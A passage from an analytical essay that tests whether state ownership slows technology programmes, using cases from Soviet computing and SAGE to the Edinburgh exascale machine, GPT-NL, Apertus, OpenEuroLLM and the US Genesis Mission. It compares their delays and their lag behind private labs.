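South Korea is Lambert's strongest case. A majority state-owned company there took an average of 5.2 years to build each reactor by repeating a standard design. Its worst delays, of about two years, followed the discovery in 2013 that too little checking had allowed suppliers to forge safety certificates for parts.

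Nuclear plant construction times have risen in Western countries and stayed short in East Asia. Benson's *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) traces part of the difference to the capacity and independence of local governments. A strong local authority can delay a national project through its own permits and objections, whoever owns the plant. If Benson is right, a national government that owned an AI developer could still wait years for a county to approve its power lines, as a private lab might.

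### Why the cases can't settle it

Examples of publicly owned nuclear projects can be chosen to support either side. The Manhattan Project, Calder Hall and the Messmer plan make state ownership look fast, while Dungeness B, Flamanville 3 and Watts Bar make it look hopelessly slow. These projects are famous because they went unusually well or badly, so they are a poor sample of what state builders normally achieve.

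There are also too few cases to separate the possible explanations. Five things might matter: public ownership, an outside threat, a standard design, strict regulation and strong demand. If each is either present or absent, they can combine in 32 ways, and the history covers only a few of them. In weapons work, threat and state ownership nearly always come together, because governments have not let private companies build their own bombs. There is no known case of a private company building one under the same pressure, or of a government building one without urgency or a rival.

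Comparing American nuclear power stations avoids some of this trouble, because public and private owners worked under one regulator at the same time. The early public plants took about as long to build as the private ones, and build times among private utilities ranged from six years to seventeen, a far wider spread than any gap between the two groups. But pouring concrete and inspecting welds have little in common with training a model. Weapons laboratories, where small teams of scientists worked on unsolved problems, are closer to AI research, though all of them worked for governments that wanted results quickly.

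## Checking the claim against state computing programmes

Private companies and governments built computers at the same time, so their progress can be compared, which isn't possible with bomb programmes. A state computing programme can miss its own deadlines, fall behind a company such as IBM, or do both.

Five problems recur in these programmes: caution, backing the wrong technology, running short of money, hearing too little from customers to notice that the product was wrong, and political stop-and-go. The argument predicts only caution, where officials pick the safe option or withhold approval. Political stop-and-go, where a new government stops what the last one started, occurred in some countries. It is also a risk of public ownership, but it involves withdrawing money rather than asking for another review. Private labs can also lose their backers suddenly.

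### The Soviet Union copies IBM

By the mid-1960s Soviet institutes had designed several good computers, but programs written for one machine generally would not run on another. IBM solved this problem in 1964 with System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that ran the same software. On 30 December 1967 the Soviet government ordered a large expansion of computer production. According to Cappiello's thesis on Soviet computing, the order made imported computers part of the plan. Over the next two years the ministries settled on building System/360-compatible machines, which they called the Unified System, or Ryad ("row").

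This looks like a clear case of caution, since officials preferred a design that already worked. Bodrova and Kalinov (2025) conclude in *How IBM Won* that each department looked after its own interests and that the leadership ignored alternatives from leading scientists. Kuzminskiy recalls that the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called the copying a great American victory.

According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*, a commission decided in January 1967 that Soviet machines should reproduce a foreign design exactly so that they could run foreign programs. V. K. Levin, the engineer who ran the pilot project, defends the choice in the two-part essay. He says nobody in the country was seriously trying to write original system software of that quality, and points out that the Western companies RCA, ICL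 and Siemens built machines along the same lines as IBM's. Because private firms also made this choice, the Soviet decision is weak evidence of specifically bureaucratic caution.

The government confirmed its choice only at the end of 1969. It had considered licences from ICL and Siemens but did not find the foreign currency for them in time. Engineers kept working on the IBM design in the meantime, so the hesitation delayed the programme by less than two years.

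Much more delay came later. *Production of Computing Technology in USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2026) compares the 1967 order with its results, using government records and declassified party files. The government planned to make 24,300 computers by 1975, build 40 new plants and rebuild 56 others, but then cut the funding to little more than a third of the planned sum. In 1971 the factories were due to make 20 of the R-20, a smaller model, but made five, and they did not have the next model, the R-30, ready for official acceptance. Both models slipped by more than a year, partly because the electronics ministry delivered the integrated circuits six to eight months late.

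Bodrova and colleagues also examined reports by the state planning agency and the state science committee, which contain an example of weak market feedback. In 1971 the computer industry reported 114.4 percent of its planned output by value, largely because factories had supplied more parts to others in the same ministry and made extra small computers. The next year, organisations under the instrument ministry received six R-20s without software and did not put them into service. The R-20 cost one and a half times as much as the older, more powerful Minsk-32. A private company with such a product would have heard from its customers quickly. Soviet planners also heard about it repeatedly, but the factories had met their targets.

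Caution therefore explains the design better than it explains the missed deadlines. The cautious choice to copy also guaranteed that the machines would lag, because a copy cannot appear before the original. The R-20 passed its international tests in December 1971, more than six years after IBM delivered its first System/360 computers and over a year after IBM announced their successor. Levin admits in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that systems able to serve a significant number of users at screens arrived only in 1985–87, when personal computers were already replacing them. A state AI developer that only reproduced what leading labs had published would also lag behind them, however quickly it worked.

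### Glushkov's network

From 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, worked on a national network of computing centres that would collect data from across the Soviet economy and help planners use it. He estimated that it would cost at least 20 billion roubles over fifteen years. *The Soviet InterNyet*, an essay by the media historian Benjamin Peters published by CIRSD, opens with Glushkov presenting the plan to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, on 1 October 1970. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it, and the Politburo approved only a much smaller version. The following spring, the party congress endorsed separate local management systems but not the network that would have joined them.

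Peters thinks the cause was competition between ministries and agencies that were supposed to cooperate but fought over who would control the network and its budget. The finance ministry did not want its rival, the Central Statistical Administration, to run such a large project. The historian Slava Gerovitch follows the proposals through a "maze of Party and government agencies" in an article whose abstract appears in P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network*.

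Glushkov's case closely fits the argument about approval points. His plan needed the consent of several bodies, and a few of them stood to lose from it. But Garbuzov seems to have been protecting his ministry's power, a motive that doesn't depend on the fear of blame the argument assumes.

Glushkov's proposed network is usually compared with ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which went online in 1969. The United States Defense Department paid for ARPANET, so one state programme succeeded where another failed. The MIT Press Bookstore's summary of Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* attributes ARPANET to well-managed state subsidies and cooperation among researchers. ARPANET's managers could start with four sites and a single agency's money. Glushkov wanted a network for an entire planned economy, and he might have failed even with the Politburo's approval, because nobody knew whether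 such an economy could be run by computer. The contrast is better evidence against giving many ministries a veto than against public ownership itself.

### Two expensive bets on intelligent machines

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that could reason. It set up a research institute, ICOT, staffed mainly by researchers on loan from Japanese electronics companies, and spent about ¥54 billion (roughly $400 million). ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, asked the companies for people under 35 because he thought older engineers would be too attached to existing machines, a request that a cautious ministry would hardly have allowed.

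The researchers based their work on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They designed special machines with many processors to do this quickly, and aimed for 100 million to a billion logical steps a second. By 1992, within about a year of the original timetable, they had working prototypes that ran at about the bottom of that range.

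Few people wanted ICOT's specialised computers. General-purpose chips had improved so fast that an ordinary workstation could run the same programs at a reasonable speed, and most customers weren't writing logic programs anyway. The ministry eventually gave the software away. The project did respectably on delivery, but its managers had fixed the main technical choice in 1982 and kept to it for a decade while private companies moved on. They made a wrong technical bet, and weak market feedback made it worse because ICOT had no customers to lose.

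The American government responded in 1983 with a risky programme of its own, the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. It wanted faster chips, parallel computers, and AI software that would use them in three military systems: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. The vehicle followed an empty road at about 3 kilometres an hour in 1985 and reached about 20 two years later. DARPA had hoped that it would plan and follow its own route across country.

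*Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, describes how the plan failed. It required chips, computers, AI software and military systems to advance together, with each layer ready when the one above needed it, but the layers advanced at different speeds. The managers who had designed the plan left in the mid-1980s, and in 1987 Jacob Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, cut the AI work sharply because he doubted that its methods would scale. DARPA kept funding parallel computing, which did better.

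The agency gave its programme managers wide discretion and they aimed too high, so it would be hard to blame this failure on caution. When Schwartz cut the AI budget, he acted much as a sceptical investor would have, and the AI companies of the time were collapsing too.

The two programmes also support the worry that state ownership pushes countries to race each other. American writers treated the Japanese project as a threat almost as soon as ministers announced it, and DARPA used that fear to win money from Congress. Neither country came close to building the intelligent machine that the other feared.

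### France and Britain back their own industries

France began its Plan Calcul in 1966, after General Electric had bought control of Bull, the main French computer company, and the American government had refused to let a French nuclear agency buy a powerful American computer. President de Gaulle's ministers wanted a national supplier, so they arranged for private French groups to form one, the CII. They gave it several hundred million francs in its first five years, along with preference in public orders. To start quickly, the CII sold an American design under licence while it developed its own.

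The company delivered computers, but it never had the money or the customers to compete with IBM, which had spent about $5 billion on System/360. Ministries bought French machines because the government wanted them to, so the CII learned little from those sales about what other buyers would choose. In 1973 the CII joined a European venture with Siemens and Philips, but in 1975 the government, under a new president, pulled it out and merged it with Honeywell-Bull, which was under American control.

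A smaller project under the same policy ended in a way Glushkov would have recognised. In the early 1970s, Louis Pouzin's team at IRIA, the research institute founded under the plan, built an experimental network called Cyclades. Its method of sending data in independent packets influenced the designers of the internet. The state telephone service preferred a different method that it could control more closely, and opened its own network in 1978. The government cut Cyclades' funding, and the network closed in 1981. Caution probably played some part, because the telephone engineers would have to answer for the method and wanted one they understood.

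In Britain, a public holding company, the National Enterprise Board, founded the chipmaker Inmos in 1978 and promised it £50 million in two halves. Its co-founder Iann Barron had an ambitious plan to build the transputer, a processor designed so that many could work together on one problem. The Conservatives, who disliked state investment in industry, won the 1979 election before Inmos had received the second £25 million. They released it only in the summer of 1980, on condition that Inmos build its factory in South Wales rather than near its designers in Bristol.

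Inmos still brought fast memory chips to market in the early 1980s. The government sold its stake to Thorn EMI, a private company, for about £95 million in 1984, just before the transputer went on general sale. Inmos's engineers, who had shares in the company, took a large technical risk under state ownership, while ministers caused the delay. The transputer did well in specialised uses, but Intel's ordinary processors improved faster, and Thorn EMI sold Inmos in 1989.

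The British government responded to Japan with the Alvey programme. John Alvey's committee reported in September 1982, ministers approved the plan the following spring, and the programme started that year. Over five years, the state contributed about £200 million and industry about £150 million to joint research on chips, software and AI. The programme ran broadly to schedule and brought together companies and universities that had seldom worked with each other. But few of the results became products that sold well, and the government turned down a larger successor. The participating firms were private and free to take risks, yet they lost ground to American and Japanese competitors. This was due less to official caution than to a budget too small to change a whole industry and the distance between the joint research and the firms' own products.

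### Two public systems that worked

SAGE, the US Air Force's air-defence system, was, like the hydrogen bomb, a response to the Soviet atomic test of August 1949. The Air Force wanted computers that would take signals from many radars, show operators where enemy bombers were and guide fighters to meet them. Nobody had built anything like it. MIT engineers had a fast experimental computer, Whirlwind, but the Navy, its first sponsor, was losing patience with its cost. An Air Force committee found Whirlwind in 1950, and the Air Force took over much of its funding. It also paid the University of Michigan to develop a rival system until 1953, when it chose MIT's.

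IBM built the computers, each with about 50,000 vacuum tubes, and the first SAGE centre began operating in New Jersey in July 1958. The control program was about a year late. SAGE cost an estimated $8 billion to $12 billion in total, more than IBM later spent on System/360. By the time the Air Force finished the network in the early 1960s, the Soviet Union was building missiles that SAGE could not stop. But no private company had a comparable real-time computer system in 1958, and IBM used what it learned from SAGE to build an airline booking system that became the model for the industry.

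Whirlwind is relevant to the design of a public AI programme. When one public sponsor became cautious, another with a stronger reason to hurry stepped in. A merged project with a single sponsor would have had no other sponsor to turn to.

Minitel came from a civilian body, the French state telephone service, the DGT. In the late 1970s the DGT was modernising a poor network and wanted more traffic on it. It proposed to lend subscribers a small screen and keyboard, free of charge, to replace the paper telephone directory. Trials began in 1980 and 1981, and the service spread nationwide within a few years. The DGT paid for millions of terminals from telephone revenue and borrowing, so it did not need parliament to vote a new grant for each batch. By the early 1990s there were more than six million terminals, which people used to look up numbers, book trains, check their bank accounts and exchange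 messages.

American companies tried to sell similar services. The newspaper group Knight-Ridder closed the best known, Viewtron, in 1986 after losing about $50 million. Viewtron's customers had to pay for their terminals, and it had too few customers to attract many services. The DGT could afford to give away the hardware and wait for use to grow. It also let independent firms offer services and collected their charges through the telephone bill, so entrepreneurs found out what people would pay for even though the state ran the network.

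Minitel is evidence about adoption more than invention. The DGT's success with Minitel also lasted too long. In 1997 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin warned that Minitel, a purely national network with limited technology, could hold back new uses. France Télécom, the DGT's successor, kept it running until 2012.

### The Edinburgh supercomputer

Britain's national supercomputer, still unfinished, is the most recent case. In October 2023 the Conservative government announced that the University of Edinburgh would host an exascale machine, able to do at least a billion billion calculations a second. The first phase was due in 2025. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved the £800 million project, along with £500 million for AI computing. The university had already spent £31 million on housing for the machine, according to BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*.

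The science department said that its predecessors had promised the money but never allocated it. Three months later the science secretary, Peter Kyle, told a parliamentary committee that the project "did not exist in the first place", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). The department kept £300 million for AI computing that was already in its budget, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*. Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer, belongs to that scheme. So announcing a project did little to protect it when the government changed, unless its money had already been allocated.

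Kyle also complained of the condemnation he had faced. He received plenty of blame for holding back, which officials are supposed to escape. On 11 June 2025, ten months after the cancellation, the government revived the machine with up to £750 million, according to Times Higher Education's *Chancellor restores £750 million fund for Edinburgh supercomputer* (2025). The criticism may have helped, though a spending review was under way in any case.

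The schedule has slipped again since then. In October 2025 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that will own the machine, told suppliers that it expected to publish the formal tender by early February 2026 and to start the contract on 1 September. It put the machine's budget at £300 million to £330 million. In the notice, published on a Cabinet Office (2026) tender site, UKRI warned that the date depended on several departments, including the Treasury, approving the business case. UKRI did not launch the purchase until the end of July. On 30 July it also declared the contract exempt from the Procurement Act, the main British purchasing law, on national security grounds.

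Mark Parsons, who directs the national supercomputing centre in Edinburgh, expects a winner to be chosen in early 2027 and service to start in the first quarter of 2028, according to EPCC (2026). Building work is going better. Contractors broke ground in June 2026, finished the steel frame by September, and were on schedule in the autumn.

Even with the exemption, the supplier will be chosen at least four months after the contract was supposed to begin. The business case is the most likely cause of the late launch, though UKRI has not said so. It had to be approved before the work could proceed, a step that is separate from purchasing law. Parsons sees one benefit in the delay, because while Britain hesitated, programmers elsewhere adapted many common scientific programs to the type of machine it will buy.

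Parsons is more critical of UKRI's decision to close ARCHER2, the current national machine, in November 2026, more than a year before its successor arrives. He calls the decision inexplicable. On the present timetable, the successor will enter service more than two years later than first planned. The cancellation accounts for ten months of that delay, and restarting the approvals accounts for much of the rest.

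The new Edinburgh machine will have 24 megawatts available. The 100,000 chips that xAI installed in Memphis in 2024 can draw about 70 megawatts on their own, so the machine will be well behind private clusters from its first day. The government never set out to match them, and most of the machine's users will be scientists.

### Counting the cases

The table sorts the ten programmes by two meanings of "slow". "Late" means the programme missed its own timetable or ended without achieving its main goal. "Behind" means private competitors had something clearly better when the programme delivered or ended. Cyclades appears under the Plan Calcul.

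| Programme | Who owned or paid for it | Public money | Late? | Behind private rivals? | Main cause of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Unified System, from 1967 | Soviet state | Little more than a third of the planned sum | Yes | Yes | Cautious design; budget cut; weak market feedback |
| Glushkov's network, from 1962 | Soviet state | Mostly refused | Yes, never built | No private rival | Ministries withheld approval |
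| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Japanese state, with companies | About ¥54 billion | No | Yes | Wrong technical bet |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | US defence research agency | About $1 billion | Yes, unfinished | No private rival for the vehicle | Overambitious bet |
| Plan Calcul, 1966–75 | Subsidised private company | Several hundred million francs in the first five years | No | Yes | Too little money; political stop-and-go |
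| Inmos, 1978–84 | State-controlled company | £50 million | Yes | Not under state ownership | Political stop-and-go |
| Alvey, 1983–88 | British state, with companies | About £200 million | No | Yes | Too little money; weak market feedback |
| SAGE, 1950s | US Air Force | $8 billion to $12 billion | Yes, by about a year | No | New and difficult software |
| Minitel, from 1980 | State telephone service | Billions of francs, from telephone revenue and loans | No | Not until the web | None at first |
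| Edinburgh supercomputer, from 2023 | British state | Up to £750 million | Yes, by over two years | Yes | Political stop-and-go; approvals |

Six programmes missed deadlines and five fell behind private rivals, but only the Soviet computers and the Edinburgh machine did both. SAGE would count as a failure if judged by deadlines and a success if judged by competitiveness, and the reverse is true of the Fifth Generation.

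Far fewer cases support the argument that bureaucratic caution slows state programmes. Caution or withheld approval was a main cause of lateness only for Glushkov's network, though it contributed in Edinburgh, and a main cause of falling behind only for the Soviet copy of IBM. If political stop-and-go and the Soviet budget cut also count, public control made four of the ten late: both Soviet programmes, Inmos and the Edinburgh machine. That total supports the argument better, but a minister who wants to avoid those delays needs to secure the money in advance, and loosening the rules would do little to prevent them.

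State ownership is weakly associated with delay in these programmes. The state owned or ran five of them (both Soviet ones, Inmos, Minitel and Edinburgh), and four of those were late. It paid companies or universities to do the work in the other five. Two of those were late, but three fell behind private rivals. With ten cases, two of them from one planned economy, the difference in delays could easily be chance.

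## Measuring state-run AI developers against private ones

State-run AI developers can be compared with private ones more closely than SAGE or Minitel could, because both groups' models can be run on the same tests. Comparisons usually find, correctly, that state-run developers trail the leading private labs by years. But those labs spend billions of dollars a year on computing, while a national programme may have €13.5 million in total. A fair comparison has to separate the effect of ownership from the effect of a small budget.

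### Lateness, raw lag and matched lag

The simplest measure is lateness, the actual release date minus the promised one. It compares a developer only with its own forecast, so a laboratory that announces each model on release day is never late, and one that promises little will look punctual.

Raw lag measures the time by which a state developer's model trails the frontier. If the model is released on date R with score s, and F(s) is the date when any model first scored that well, the raw lag is R − F(s). The scores must come from a common index that combines the results of many tests, such as the one the research group Epoch AI publishes.

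Matched lag compares the model only with private labs of similar means. Let c be the computing power that the state developer used, and F_c(s) the date when a private lab first scored s with no more than c. The matched lag is R − F_c(s), and the two measures are related as follows:

raw lag = matched lag + [F_c(s) − F(s)]

The term in brackets is the time that small private labs needed to catch up with the frontier, so it has nothing to do with state ownership. If the leader reached a score in January 2024, a small private lab in January 2025 and a state developer in July 2025, the raw lag is 18 months and the matched lag is six. The other twelve months are due to the state developer's small size. The same calculation works with money in place of computing power.

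Even a matched lag overstates the effect of ownership. Developers usually publish the computing power used for the final training run but not for the experiments before it, which can use more. F_c(s) is also based on the fastest of many private labs, and most companies with a small budget never reach the score, so an average private lab would have a matched lag too. The rest of the lag may come from unusual goals or weaker methods as well as from caution.

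### Abu Dhabi and Switzerland

Abu Dhabi's government runs the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes the Falcon models. TII moved quickly at first. In September 2023 it released Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. TII ranked it just behind GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

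TII has since concentrated on small models. The largest model in its Falcon-H1 family, released in May 2025, has 34 billion parameters. In TII's own tests, it matched or beat Qwen3-32B, a similarly sized model that the private Chinese company Alibaba had released three weeks earlier. That makes the matched lag close to zero, although developers tend to choose tests that favor their models. The raw lag had grown because the leading labs were by then training much larger systems.

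TII's experience suggests that a state developer can keep pace with private labs of its size. TII rents computing power and recruits researchers from abroad, and a small group of officials controls its money. A public laboratory in a democracy would find those conditions hard to copy.

Switzerland's Apertus model came from two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre. In July 2025 the developers promised a release in late summer, and they released it on 2 September. They trained the larger of its two versions, which has 70 billion parameters, on 4,096 chips of the Alps supercomputer. The centre already owned Alps, so the project did not have to wait for a purchase.

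In the developers' own tests of general reasoning, the larger version of Apertus did about as well as Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in July 2024 after a final training run of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B was roughly as good as the first GPT-4, from March 2023. By this rough comparison, Apertus had a raw lag of a little over 29 months. About 16 of those months reflect the difference between frontier and modest computing power, and about 13 are matched lag.

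Caution doesn't easily explain the 13 months. The Swiss programme began only in December 2023, when Meta was already well advanced. The Swiss researchers also trained on more than a thousand languages, with a large share of the text not in English, which does little for scores on mostly English tests. And Meta could run far more experiments before its final training run.

### Asking permission for data

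The Dutch model GPT-NL took much longer to reach the training stage. TNO, a public research organisation, launched the project at the end of 2023 with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the computing cooperative of Dutch universities. The economics ministry gave the project €13.5 million. The partners decided to train only on text they had explicit permission to use, according to Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026).

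Training began in June 2025, about a year and a half after the launch. According to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025), the model was due to be ready for first use in the last quarter of that year. CIO Platform's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026) reported that it was ready on 26 February 2026, so it was about two months late.

The "ready" model was a test version. Five organisations were running feasibility studies with it, and its developers planned a wider commercial launch for the second half of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026). At the end of June, *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026), a notice from CENL, the association of European national libraries, still described the model as under development.

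Clearing the data rights delayed training by at most the year and a half that preceded it, and the partners also had to assemble a team and write software in that time. The Dutch national library joined the project's content board in 2024 and supplied out-of-copyright text, and the central bank and the Utrecht archives contributed documents. The team evidently began training without waiting for every permission, since the largest agreement, with the country's news publishers, came later, in July 2025. Selmar Smit, one of the project's founders, called that agreement "the biggest milestone so far" in an interview with the Dutch technology site IO+.

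Arcee AI, a private American lab with a similar budget, built an open model with 400 billion parameters for about $20 million (Dina, 2026, *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*). The work took roughly half a year, while GPT-NL needed a little over two years to produce a test version. However, Arcee had already trained smaller models and did not ask each text's owner before using it.

The Dutch partners chose this delay because lawful data was a large part of their goal. They claim that GPT-NL is the only language model that complies with the GDPR, the European privacy law. Even if others do too, a police force or ministry can use GPT-NL on sensitive files with less legal risk. According to a later article in IO+, the developers designed it for such controlled settings and not as a general chatbot, so a general index would measure it poorly.

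The permissions also protect the project from lawsuits. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, roughly a hundred times GPT-NL's grant. A small public project could not survive such a bill, but Anthropic was growing fast enough to pay it, and the time it gained was probably worth more than the settlement.

Apertus shows that a public developer can respect data owners with less delay. The Swiss team used software to filter out text from websites that had told AI companies' crawlers to stay away, including copies collected before the refusals. This removed roughly 8 percent of the English text. The method protects owners less than the Dutch one, since it assumes that owners who have said nothing consent.

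### Waiting for computing time

Limited access to computers has held up OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open models in all the official EU languages. It started in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, of which the EU pays a little over half. Charles University in Prague coordinates about twenty universities, companies and computing centres. *OpenEuroLLM*, from the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform, lists them.

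The project received its main allocation of computing time ten months after it began. In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced more than ten million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour) on four machines belonging to EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million for the final training run of its V3 model, so the EU's allocation is large enough for a strong model. However, some of the EU's hours are on older chips, and engineers must adapt their software to the different hardware in each machine.

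After its first year, OpenEuroLLM had trained test models with two billion parameters. It planned to release an eight-billion-parameter model by the next summer and a larger one after that, and said it would need more computing time (OpenEuroLLM, 2026). DeepSeek released V3 only 17 months after it was founded, although its parent company had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before then. OpenEuroLLM's final models are not due until the project ends in early 2028, so it may be slow but still on schedule.

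In slides from 2025, researchers on EuroLLM, a separate EU-funded project, reported that peer review of applications for computing time took six months, and complained that this "kills EU's competitiveness". They also mentioned queues and hardware faults, but described the problems overall as a few hiccups.

Europe's public supercomputers use peer review because scientists from many fields share them, and someone has to choose between a language model and a climate simulation. This approval step is burdensome, but it doesn't depend on anyone's fear of blame. An AI developer with its own machines would not face it. By 2026, EuroLLM had a further grant of two million GPU-hours on Jupiter, Europe's fastest machine, according to the University of Edinburgh, a partner in the project.

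The EU's planned AI gigafactories are meant to relieve the shortage. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed €20 billion for up to five sites, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and by June it had received 76 expressions of interest. It planned to invite formal bids at the end of 2025, then moved the date into 2026. The EU first had to amend the regulation that governs EuroHPC, which it did in January 2026, eleven months after the announcement. xAI says it built a cluster the size of one planned site in 122 days. The gigafactories would be shared ventures, with private investors supposed to provide much of the money, and would supply computing power to other organisations that train the models.

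### Chinese state institutes and DeepSeek

China has both state-backed institutes and private labs, and they work under the same American limits on chip exports. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), founded in 2018 with support from the city and the science ministry, was an early developer of large models. In 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Tang Jie, who led the Wu Dao work, had also co-founded the private company Zhipu. Yang Zhilin, who worked on the project, founded another private company, Moonshot, in 2023. Both companies became leading Chinese developers of language models.

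BAAI moved towards other research. Its 2025 releases included RoboBrain 2.0, which controls robots, and Emu3.5, which generates images and text. An index of general ability would rank the institute far behind, but it would mostly measure work the institute no longer focused on. The United States also added BAAI to its trade blacklist in March 2025, which made American chips harder to get.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state-backed institute, avoided most of the lag by building on a private company's model. It made Intern-S1, a scientific model released in July 2025, by further training Alibaba's openly available Qwen3, then three months old. The laboratory got a strong model quickly, but its speed depended on Alibaba's willingness to release Qwen3 openly.

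DeepSeek, owned by the founder of a Chinese hedge fund and his associates, is the private comparison. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had first appeared in preview four months earlier. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model R1 is built on, at $5.6 million, excluding staff, experiments and the chips themselves. V3 came out eight months before Apertus, took fewer chip-hours to train and was far more capable, so better methods evidently account for some gaps that computing power can't.

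In China, then, a private lab, DeepSeek, came closest to the frontier. But most of the many other private Chinese developers achieved much less, and the two institutes had other aims. The state can also delay a private lab without owning it. In August 2025, the press reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that technical failures during that training had delayed the model.

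### The Genesis Mission

The American government has published deadlines for the Genesis Mission, its programme to use AI in science, which makes lateness easy to check. President Trump's order of 24 November 2025, printed in Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), told the Energy Department to build a platform that joins its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. Three of its deadlines can be set against what the department did:

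- **23 January 2026 (day 60):** send the White House a list of at least 20 scientific challenges. The department published 26 on 12 February, according to Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026). The White House had another 30 days after receiving the list to expand it, so the publication date fits the timetable.
- **24 March (day 120):** have a plan, with security measures, for bringing in outside data. Slides that the Department of Energy (2026) dated 27 March show experts still devising a plan for cybersecurity and the vetting of users. If that was part of the required plan, it was at least three days late.
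- **21 August (day 270):** "seek to demonstrate" a first working version on at least one challenge, if Congress had provided the money. The department showed the platform on 22 July, 30 days early.

The demonstration came early, but it was only a recorded video, which the organisers played after "several delays and false starts", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). Some of the audience were disappointed. The early date is weak evidence of speed, because the department only had to "seek to" demonstrate the platform and so could hardly have missed its deadline.

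Earlier work also helped the programme start quickly. The department announced $320 million in awards within three weeks of the order (Zhang, 2025), but some of the money went to programmes it had opened to applicants in 2024. Later awards came about three weeks late. In July officials expected to name the remaining larger projects by mid-September, but they announced $159 million for them on 8 October, according to Graham (2026) in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*.

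Darío Gil, who directs the mission, blames a lack of funding. In January he told a trade show that results would come "on an ongoing basis" (FedScoop, *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*). By late November he was saying "we are limited by funding" (FedScoop, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Both chambers of Congress had rejected the White House's request for a $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee had proposed at most $467.8 million for Genesis work. The laboratories were running on the previous year's funding under a temporary law due to expire on 11 December.

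A director asking for a bigger budget has reason to name money as the obstacle, but the timing of the spending bills supports his claim. The programme also has other support. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies. Industry has committed $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to models.

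Purchasing rules seem to have caused the platform's users little trouble. Approved researchers can choose among models through one gateway, and the department arranges access once so that each research team doesn't have to. The department's video advertised "No waiting on procurement". But setting up a shared login for laboratories, universities and companies took months, and a manager at Oak Ridge National Laboratory described it as both an administrative and a technical problem.

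The Department of Energy turned to Arcee for its first openly available scientific model, Genesis-Science-1. The company secured the computing power and will train the model and prepare it for release, according to Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026). Government scientists contribute expertise, and outside groups can offer data, which reviewers put through five checks, including one for "rights and handling". The Department of Energy (2026) set 14 August as the first deadline for applications and 28 August as the deadline for delivering the chosen data.

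Two weeks is much shorter than the Dutch project's year and a half. Under the American method, people offering data are asked to state the terms of use, whereas TNO and its partners had to find willing owners. Genesis is therefore a test of how fast a government can assemble private tools, and provides little evidence of how fast it could build a frontier model itself.

### NIPRGPT and the tools that followed it

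The US Air Force launched NIPRGPT, a chatbot for its unclassified network, in June 2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Its research laboratory built it on customised versions of publicly available models. The Air Force never named the models, but they reportedly included Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. Because the Air Force trained no frontier model for it, NIPRGPT is evidence about how soon a government can put AI to use rather than how quickly it can develop it.

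On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a chatbot service for the whole department. Google Cloud (2025) supplied its first model, a version of Gemini, for three million staff. The Air Force had been running its own tool for 18 months before the department had a commercial one for everybody. The Pentagon later added ChatGPT and Grok (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*).

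Security approval explains part of this order of events. Officials must authorise a company's ordinary chatbot before it can handle sensitive military information, while the Air Force could test its own system, NIPRGPT, inside its own network. NIPRGPT had authority to operate, according to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025). But one service's approval did not bind the others, and in April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks over data security concerns.

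After GenAI.mil launched, the Air Force closed its own tool, NIPRGPT, on 31 December 2025, when a contract ended. That was months sooner than planned, according to a memo obtained by the news site DefenseScoop. A spokesperson said that lessons from NIPRGPT had shaped the requirements and guardrails for its successor. The Air Force had a reason to describe a cancelled project favorably, but building an early prototype and later replacing it with a better-supplied commercial service is a sensible use of public money.

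### Comparing the cases

Few of the projects in the table have comparable scores, so the third column gives a matched lag only for Falcon-H1 and Apertus. For the others, it gives the nearest available comparison with private work.

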